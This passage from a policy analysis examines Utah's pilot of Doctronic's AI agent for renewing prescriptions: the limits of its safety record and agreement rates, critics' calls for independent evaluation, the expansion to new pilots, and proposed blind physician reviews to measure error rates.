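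That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, when patients may receive the medicine before a physician reviews the request. The safety record from phase one reflects the work of both the agent and the physician, and the agent's record without the physician could be worse.

The same caution applies to the absence of reported harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. During that time, physicians had been able to block the renewals they doubted. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of, and a patient who ends up in hospital has no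 particular reason to tell the company.

According to the same page, Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where the agent and its physicians disagreed, and found nothing worse than "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about the disagreements, but the ratings don't cover renewals that both the agent and the physicians approved. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions, which seems right given the data.

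Other critics have focused on accountability. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, credited the state with meaningful safeguards but pointed to limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation and public reporting. She also warned that a company may change its product substantially after approval without the same scrutiny. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

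Mello's warning about changes is already relevant. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, in response to the escalations that physicians considered overly cautious. Physicians would have renewed only 31% of the escalated requests. Unless the agent could distinguish those from the other 69%, approving more requests would also mean renewing more of the ones that physicians wanted to question. Part 3C does not require a changed agent to return to an earlier phase.

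### Outside evaluation and new pilots

The state has responded to some of this criticism. Its slides for the medical board list an independent evaluation, better access to patients' records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. They also name an advisory group on healthcare AI that includes doctors, pharmacists and Mello. The slides describe part of the outside work as "third-party validation of reported data". If this means checking that Doctronic counted its agreements correctly, it would make the 91% more trustworthy as an agreement rate. To find out how many of those agreements were mistakes, the evaluators would also have to decide cases themselves.

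Phase one has lasted longer than the limit of 250 patients might suggest. In July 2026, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Under the agreement, a physician would still have to review each phase-two decision afterwards. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

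That month the state expanded the programme with three new pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026), and outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

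Writing a first prescription is riskier than renewing one, because no doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has not taken it before. The Doctronic figures are therefore poor evidence for the acne pilot, even if its physicians agree with the agent equally often.

### Which further reviews would settle the open questions

The May figures show that Doctronic's physicians seldom objected to the agent's renewals when they reviewed the information it had collected, and that when they did object, a colleague usually thought the objection unnecessary. This is a reasonable basis for continuing a trial in which physicians approve every renewal, but it is not enough to justify issuing prescriptions before a physician has seen them, because the figures can't show how many of the approved renewals were wrong.

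The cheapest improvement would be to have second physicians read a random sample of the first physicians' approvals, mixed with the objections so that they can't tell which is which. If they questioned 13 of 200 approvals (6.5%), the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 11%. The state would then know that two physicians agree less often on these renewals than the first physician agrees with the agent. The overly cautious escalations need the same blind second review before the company uses them to adjust the agent.

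Phase two offers a better opportunity, because physicians must already review every decision for 1,000 patients. They could decide each case before seeing the agent's decision, which would remove its influence on their judgment without adding any reviews. Having two physicians independently decide a few hundred of these cases would also provide the human baseline mentioned in the state's slides.

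None of these reviews would find mistakes caused by missing information. To find them, independent clinicians would have to take a random sample of approved renewals, get each patient's full medical record and recent test results, and decide whether the renewal was right. Some patients will already have agreed to share their records under the office's recommendation, but they may differ from patients who refuse or have no regular doctor, so the sample should include both groups. For patients without records, a telehealth appointment and a blood test could fill some of the gaps. Following patients for a few months through hospital and pharmacy data would catch some of the harm that nobody reports to the company.

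If full checks covered one renewal for each of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.24%, or one in 400. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug. The permitted list includes vitamin C and melatonin as well as blood thinners, and a high overall agreement rate could come mostly from drugs that almost anyone would renew. The state should therefore publish the four counts for each class of medicine.
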